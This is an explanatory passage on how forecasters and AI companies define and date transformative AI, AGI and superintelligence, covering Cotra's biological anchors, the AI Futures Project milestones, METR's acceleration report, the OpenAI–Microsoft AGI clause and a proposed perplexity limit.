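A target of this kind depends on what people do with AI as well as on what AI can do. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) gives the example of mass surveillance, which is already possible with enough money. Whether it permanently strengthens authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on technology. The same AI system could therefore be transformative in some circumstances but not others, and a forecaster would have to predict laws and elections too. Karnofsky's job-based description avoids this problem because it depends only on what AI could do and at what cost, but AI could meet it without causing the transition he cared about.

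It may also be impossible to recognise TAI until long after it arrives. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who support the concept, concede that nobody can be certain in advance which systems would qualify. Karnofsky intended his longer definition to help people judge whether TAI had been developed. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, separates the date of the technology from the date of its effects. Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that by 2036 AI would have more or less locked in an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, though the impact itself might come later. This makes the forecast clearer but not much easier to score, since people in 2036 may well disagree about what is locked in.

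The word "transformative" can refer to very different amounts of change. In Muehlhauser's experience, most people who read the definition of transformative AI misunderstood it, perhaps because they had often heard of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. In his charts of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, the change that followed the first Industrial Revolution was much larger than the changes from the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

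Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found writers using "transformative AI" for both scales of change, and sometimes for the AI that businesses already had. They proposed two grades:

| Grade | Comparable to the effects of | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative AI | Electricity, the internal combustion engine or nuclear power | Learning algorithms in use across most of the economy |
| Radically transformative AI | The agricultural or industrial revolution | HLMI |

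Both grades require irreversible change. How radical the change is depends on how much of life it affects, how basic those parts of life are, and how large and sudden it is. Nuclear weapons, for example, suddenly and permanently changed conflict between great powers, but they affected fewer parts of life than electricity did.

Karnofsky's TAI corresponds to the higher grade. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the lower grade would very probably come first, as steam power came before the full Industrial Revolution. A forecast of "transformative AI" in their sense should therefore usually have an earlier date than one in Karnofsky's. In its next major forecast, Open Philanthropy still used "transformative AI" to mean the larger change.

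### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, made that forecast in a draft report in 2020. She needed a definition she could use in a model, so she replaced the comparison to the Industrial Revolution with a growth rate. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she describes TAI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Annual growth would rise from about 2.8% to 32%. Her report counted the growth that the software would cause if people used it everywhere it was profitable, so slow adoption would not delay the forecast date.

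Cotra's "biological anchors" linked a growth rate to the kind of machine that could produce it, using the human brain as a guide to how much computation a transformative model might need. She estimated the model's size from the brain's computation, then used scaling laws, which relate a model's size to the data it needs, to estimate the computation required to train it. That estimate also depended on how long the model must work before it receives feedback on its performance. This takes about a second for a language model predicting the next word, but might take hours for a model learning a difficult new skill. Finally, she projected improvements in algorithms, the falling price of computation and how much the largest developers would spend.

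The forecast date was the year in which a developer could afford the training run. Epoch AI notes that Cotra spread her probability over several anchors and reserved 10% for the chance that all of them were much too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the results as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and said these figures were close to her overall view at the time.

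The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits the report with anticipating the AI boom and recognising that larger models would keep improving. Cotra had abandoned the 2050 date long before that retrospective.

### From 2050 to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, brought her median forward by ten years.

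| Chance of TAI | Year in the 2020 forecast | Year in the 2022 forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Her first reason, in a list ordered roughly by importance, was that she had begun "picturing a more specific and somewhat lower bar for TAI". In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would probably be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning research and engineering, because AI that did this could build the AI that automated the rest of science. If human developers needed another ten years to build an AI scientist, she reasoned, AI developers working ten times faster would need about one.

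The next two reasons depended heavily on this lower bar. Cotra had thought that a transformative model would need to learn new skills efficiently, which would make its training expensive. She had seen little evidence that this kind of training was getting cheaper, but an AI that only had to speed up AI research might not need it. She also gave more weight to an idea she already had in 2020, that something like a much larger language model would be enough, because the lower bar made it more plausible.

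She also corrected the model to allow for AI's profits attracting more research money and for early AI helping with research. She found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. At her assumed rate of one doubling every 2.5 years, that is about eight years of progress in hardware prices. The correction moved her median by less than that, because algorithms were improving and spending was rising too.

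Only two of her reasons for an earlier date were mainly about new AI results. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, but she had expected that, so it changed her estimate only modestly. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted, and she wasn't sure how much weight to give this. She also had some weaker reasons for a later date.

Cotra did not say how many of the ten years came from each reason, but her ranking suggests that the lower bar mattered more than the evidence from 2020 to 2022. It is less clear whether this counts as changing the question. The written definition still concerned economic growth, and she had revised her view of which machine could cause it. In practice, though, she was now forecasting an earlier point in the same chain of events, when AI takes over AI research, rather than the later point when it can do nearly all remote work.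 A target defined by its effects can shift in this way without being reworded.

It also affects how to read a calculation in her update. Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and she compared the odds:

(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3.

She concluded that her observations and further thinking were three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. If the two probabilities refer to somewhat different machines, part of that factor of three comes from the less demanding definition, not from what she had learned about the pace of AI.

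### Milestones in AI research

By the mid-2020s, several forecasters were directly predicting when AI research would be automated. In January 2026, Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to call for clearer milestones than "AGI". She proposed tracking the automation of AI research separately from that of AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants. Each would reach its last stage when the help people could give was no longer worth the trouble of dealing with them.

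The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses three milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines two of them. Automated Coder (AC) is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The third milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), falls between these two and is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

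An invented company shows how the AC test works. Suppose that its output of software can be measured in units:

| | Engineers with AI | Engineers without AI | AI without engineers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Second year | 200 | 40 | 60 |

In the first year, the company would rather lose its AI than its engineers. In the second year, it would rather lose the engineers, so AC has arrived. It still has no reason to dismiss them, because without them its output would fall from 200 units to 60. AC therefore tests whether automation is feasible, and an outsider could not detect it by counting the company's employees.

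A forecaster's median date for SAR should be no earlier than for AC, because an AI that can replace a research team has to write the team's code. The median date for TED-AI should be no earlier than for SAR, because an AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task should be able to do AI research.

### The forecasts of 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the project's forecasters, revised their dates repeatedly during 2026.

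| Forecast | Kokotajlo, AC | Lifland, AC | Kokotajlo, SAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 | end of 2028 |
| November | | | 2027 |

The April revision came mostly from evidence. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, the task lengths that METR tracks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AC required, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The definition of AC stayed the same. With a constant doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone would bring AC forward by just over six months, about a third of the total change.

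Going from METR's April figure of 1.5 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes about ten doublings. At four months each, these would last until late 2029, so a median of mid-2028 seems to depend on the trend speeding up.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any does. They preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simple version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months and puts AC in May 2028. His overall forecast was earlier, partly because the full model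 lets AI accelerate its own development.

The forecast date depends heavily on the estimate of current uplift. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. Lifland's overall forecast was much less certain than either date suggests, with a 10% chance of AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance of AC after October 2070.

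The August update also resolved an ambiguity in the forecasts. Some forecasters had predicted when the milestones would actually arrive, and others when they would arrive if nobody slowed AI down. They decided to forecast only the case in which AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is possible would give an earlier date for this case than for what will actually happen. Part of any change in the dates between April and August could therefore come from the new condition.

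### The METR report

The largest revision followed in November. After an eleven-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

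Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computation, so if computation grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms in turn requires both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra thought the current figure might be about ten, because discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's employees informally reported about twelve. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report.

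Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expected SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, and they named the METR report as the biggest single reason. Simple extrapolations gave SAR dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027.

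Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind that figure. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, but a company that relied on AI systems for all its research would need them to choose worthwhile questions too.

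Even so, the forecasts moved further than the headline dates suggest, because those dates are for different milestones. Kokotajlo's AC date was mid-2028 in April, and his SAR date was 2027 in November, about a year earlier. SAR is the harder milestone, so his April date for it should have been later than mid-2028. In August, his SAR date was about thirteen months after his AC date. If the gap was similar in April, his SAR date was about mid-2029 then and had moved roughly two years earlier by November. Comparing his August AC date, November 2027, with his November SAR date would hide almost all of the change between those months, although his SAR date moved about a year earlier in under three months.

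The November forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same update, Lifland and colleagues urged AI companies to pause or substantially slow their work, because they thought the companies were not on track to make such a system safe. If the companies paused or slowed and SAR did not arrive in 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong.

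## The AI companies' targets, from 2018

OpenAI adopted AGI as its goal when it was founded in 2015 and later made the term part of a contract, so the definition mattered to people other than forecasters. Its 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles Nilsson's employment test, but Nilsson required only acceptable work, whereas OpenAI's definition requires machines to do better than people and need little supervision. The definition is a feasibility target, and it doesn't specify how to measure "most". If desk work made up more than half of all work by wages but less than half by hours, an AI without a robot body could meet the definition only when work is measured by wages.

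OpenAI's charter has no test for AGI and no date, but one of its promises depends on a forecast. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which means a median date less than two years away. To apply this rule, OpenAI would have to decide what counts as success. It has also defined AGI more loosely, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

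### The Microsoft contract

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, agreed by contract to lose some of its access to OpenAI's future technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the contract defined AGI much as the charter did but also required the systems to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

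Profit is much easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it is a poor measure of general ability. A company could earn $100 billion from AI that does a few lucrative tasks well, or earn little from AI that outperforms people at nearly everything because competitors sell the same thing cheaply. The profit condition also made the contract's target similar to an adoption target, since AI earns nothing until customers pay for it.

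Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, writes that by August 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and was reportedly pushing to remove the clause. She also cites a Wired report that OpenAI staff had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder to declare AGI later. A revised contract gave the decision to an independent panel (iClarified, 2026).

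In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms that ended the AGI clause (Willison, 2026), so a declaration of AGI would no longer change what either company owes the other. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft also keeps a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, according to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*.

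### "Powerful AI" and superintelligence

Dario Amodei, one of the researchers whose views Karnofsky had relied on in 2016, was running OpenAI's rival Anthropic by 2024. In an essay that October, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he used "powerful AI" instead of "AGI". According to Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence*, he wanted to avoid the "sci-fi baggage and hype" of the older terms. He defined powerful AI by a list of abilities and wrote, in the passage that BrothersJudd reprints, that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

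In January 2026, Amodei repeated the full definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, and he saw "a very strong chance" of it within the next few years. The earliest date he named had therefore moved from 2026 to 2027 in fifteen months, while the target stayed the same. He gave no median date in either essay, so his central estimate may not have changed.

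Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. Wiggers (2025) notes in *OpenAI is turning its attention to ‘superintelligence’* that Altman did not specify which definition of AGI he meant. Altman also did not define superintelligence or give a date for it. In September 2024 he had written that it might be "a few thousand days" away, which would be between 2030 and 2035 if he meant two to four thousand.

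Other companies adopted the word "superintelligence" with even less detail. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build only safe superintelligence, and set no test or date for it. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised "personal superintelligence" that would help each user pursue their own goals. He wrote that superintelligence was in sight, but did not say when it would arrive or how anyone would recognise it. In November 2025 Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman proposed "humanist superintelligence", with no general test or date. "Personal" and "humanist" describe whom the AI should serve, rather than what it must be able to do. One of Suleyman's examples, a medical superintelligence that diagnoses illness at expert level, would not meet Bostrom's definition because it covers only one domain.

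### Why the companies changed their terms

Altman explained in August 2025 that AGI is "not a super-useful term". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes this argument more fully. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, whose differences hardly mattered while AI was far from all of them. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others because their abilities are so uneven. By early 2026 serious people had announced at least three times that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. Toner would rather people name specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

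The term AGI had been vague since the 2000s, so its vagueness alone does not explain why executives dropped it when they did. Most of them also replaced it with a term that was no clearer. Toner accepts that superintelligence is also vague, and finds it useful only because it is still some way beyond current systems. Amodei is the exception, because he gave his new term a much more detailed definition.

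A second possibility is that AI had already passed the older definitions. This is part of Toner's argument, and it fits Altman's statement of January 2025, which made AGI sound nearly solved. It fits badly with that August, when OpenAI had just released GPT-5 and many people found it disappointing. Goldman reports that talk of AGI faded partly because progress looked slower than the companies had suggested. A company might stop talking about a target because it has nearly reached it or because it promised it too soon.

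Commercial motives could explain the change in either case. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Goldman that companies were playing down the term to avoid regulation while still discussing AGI privately with investors. The Microsoft clause is better evidence than either accusation because it gave the definition of AGI direct financial consequences for OpenAI, but it does not show that Altman changed his language for that reason.

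For Meta and Microsoft, the evidence is mostly about timing. Meta put "superintelligence" in the name of its new laboratory during an expensive campaign to recruit researchers. Microsoft announced its superintelligence team nine days after a revised contract with OpenAI freed it to pursue AGI on its own, which explains why it could start the project then but not why it chose that name.

### Has "powerful AI" arrived?

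Amodei's definition is detailed enough to check against the AI systems of late 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists many of these systems' recent achievements. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects test scores for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. The table splits Amodei's longer clauses so that each part gets its own verdict.

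| Amodei's requirement | AI systems in late 2026 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | Clearly strong enough in mathematics; no agreed comparison for the rest | Undecidable |
| Can prove unsolved theorems | AI produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum speed-ups | Met |
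| Can write difficult codebases from scratch | AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, but from an existing design | Probably met |
| Can write extremely good novels | A matter of taste | Undecidable |
| Has all the interfaces of a person working remotely | Models handle text, sound and images, browse the internet and operate computers | Met |
| Uses them with more skill than the most capable people | Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench | Unmet |
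| Completes tasks of hours, days or weeks alone, asking for clarification when necessary | Hours and often days in software; little evidence for weeks in other work | Partly met |
| Can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Possible wherever the equipment has a software interface | Met, but the clause sets no level of skill |
| Its training hardware can run millions of copies | Amodei expected large enough clusters by about 2027 | Undecidable from outside |
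| Takes in information and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed | Models read several books in seconds; the speed of their actions depends on the task | Met for reading |
| Copies work separately or together, like human colleagues | Groups of AI agents propose and rank new uses for existing drugs | Met on a small scale |

The "unmet" verdict is partly a judgment, because the scores do not include results for the most capable people on the same tasks. To meet the requirement, Astra would have to be far ahead of those people despite failing a large share of the tests, which seems unlikely. Amodei required every property on the list, so one clear failure means powerful AI has not arrived. By the implication rule, a forecaster's median date for powerful AI cannot be earlier than their median date for its hardest requirement. The hardest requirement might be the number of copies, which depends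 on how many chips a company owns as well as on its model's ability.

The AGI Society raises the further problem of which system gets the credit. In September OpenAI also proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it. Amodei's definition allows for several models working together, so the pair might count as one system. But outsiders cannot test the stronger model on office software or anything else.

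### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he would leave readers to decide whether it was AGI, but that "I think we're there". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that Altman had said on a podcast days earlier that AGI was "like an irrelevant marketing term".

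Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived". He had announced this before, and TechRadar, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’*, suspected him of trying to sell Nvidia's next processors. Brockman also had a product to sell, but the Microsoft clause cannot have been his motive because it had ended more than four months earlier.

Neither man offered a definition or a test, so the AGI Society, which runs the conferences that grew out of the early AGI community, assessed Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed. Its only evidence on Turing's game came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed measures of general intelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had suggested ten very different tasks and said that success on at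 least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The Society concluded that AGI has no generally accepted empirical test.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on test conditions. In this test, an AI explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The organisers warned in advance against treating even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

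Researchers who know the term well also disagreed. Musser interviewed three of them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. He treats generality as separate from level of ability, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but not very good. Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do from far less reading, whereas today's models are trained on most of the internet. Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and he still sees no creative spark in it.

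These three largely agree about what the models can do but disagree about whether AGI requires breadth, efficient learning or creativity. Another impressive test score would therefore probably not change any of their minds. Forecasts can differ for the same reason. A person could accept Brockman's claim and still agree with the LEAP panel's conditional median of 2050, because the panel was forecasting a much more demanding kind of AGI.

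### Defining and limiting superintelligence

A US order of 29 September 2026 renamed AI "Super Intelligence". If the name covers all AI, including spam filters and chess programs, then superintelligence in this sense has existed for decades. Forecasters who use the word "superintelligence" now have to make clear that they don't mean it in the US government's sense.

Google DeepMind's researchers set a much higher target. In November, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) described the period beyond AGI as increasingly a matter for empirical research. The longer report by Genewein and colleagues defines AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. On virtually all tasks, artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It should also be at least ten times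 faster. If the group had 20,000 members, ASI would have to beat 200,000 person-years of expert work in a year or less.

The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010. Otherwise they could build an ASI to solve the problem for them, and no machine could pass. Bostrom did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence, whereas Genewein and colleagues compare an ASI with something like a whole research field and allow it to consist of millions of copies.

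This leaves a wide gap between their AGI and their ASI. An AI that matched human experts across the board would fall between the two, although other researchers might call it AGI or superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues give no date for either. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11), but they do not know how much ability each tenfold increase will add. Their test cannot be run, because it would require assembling thousands of experts and taking away everything invented since 2010. The nearest practical substitute is solving a problem that a research field has failed to solve for decades, but this shows superhuman ability only in that field.

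On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit based on something easier to measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to each word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, then

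perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*).

Suppose a text has four words and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

A company can compute a model's perplexity in an afternoon, whereas it can't make DeepMind's comparison with experts that quickly. But a limit based on perplexity needs a threshold, and nobody knows which perplexity corresponds to superintelligence. Language models have predicted text better than people for years while remaining worse at many jobs, so a better-than-human score is weak evidence of superintelligence.

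Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also expected it to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting the next word, so a company could stay within the limit while its AI became more powerful.
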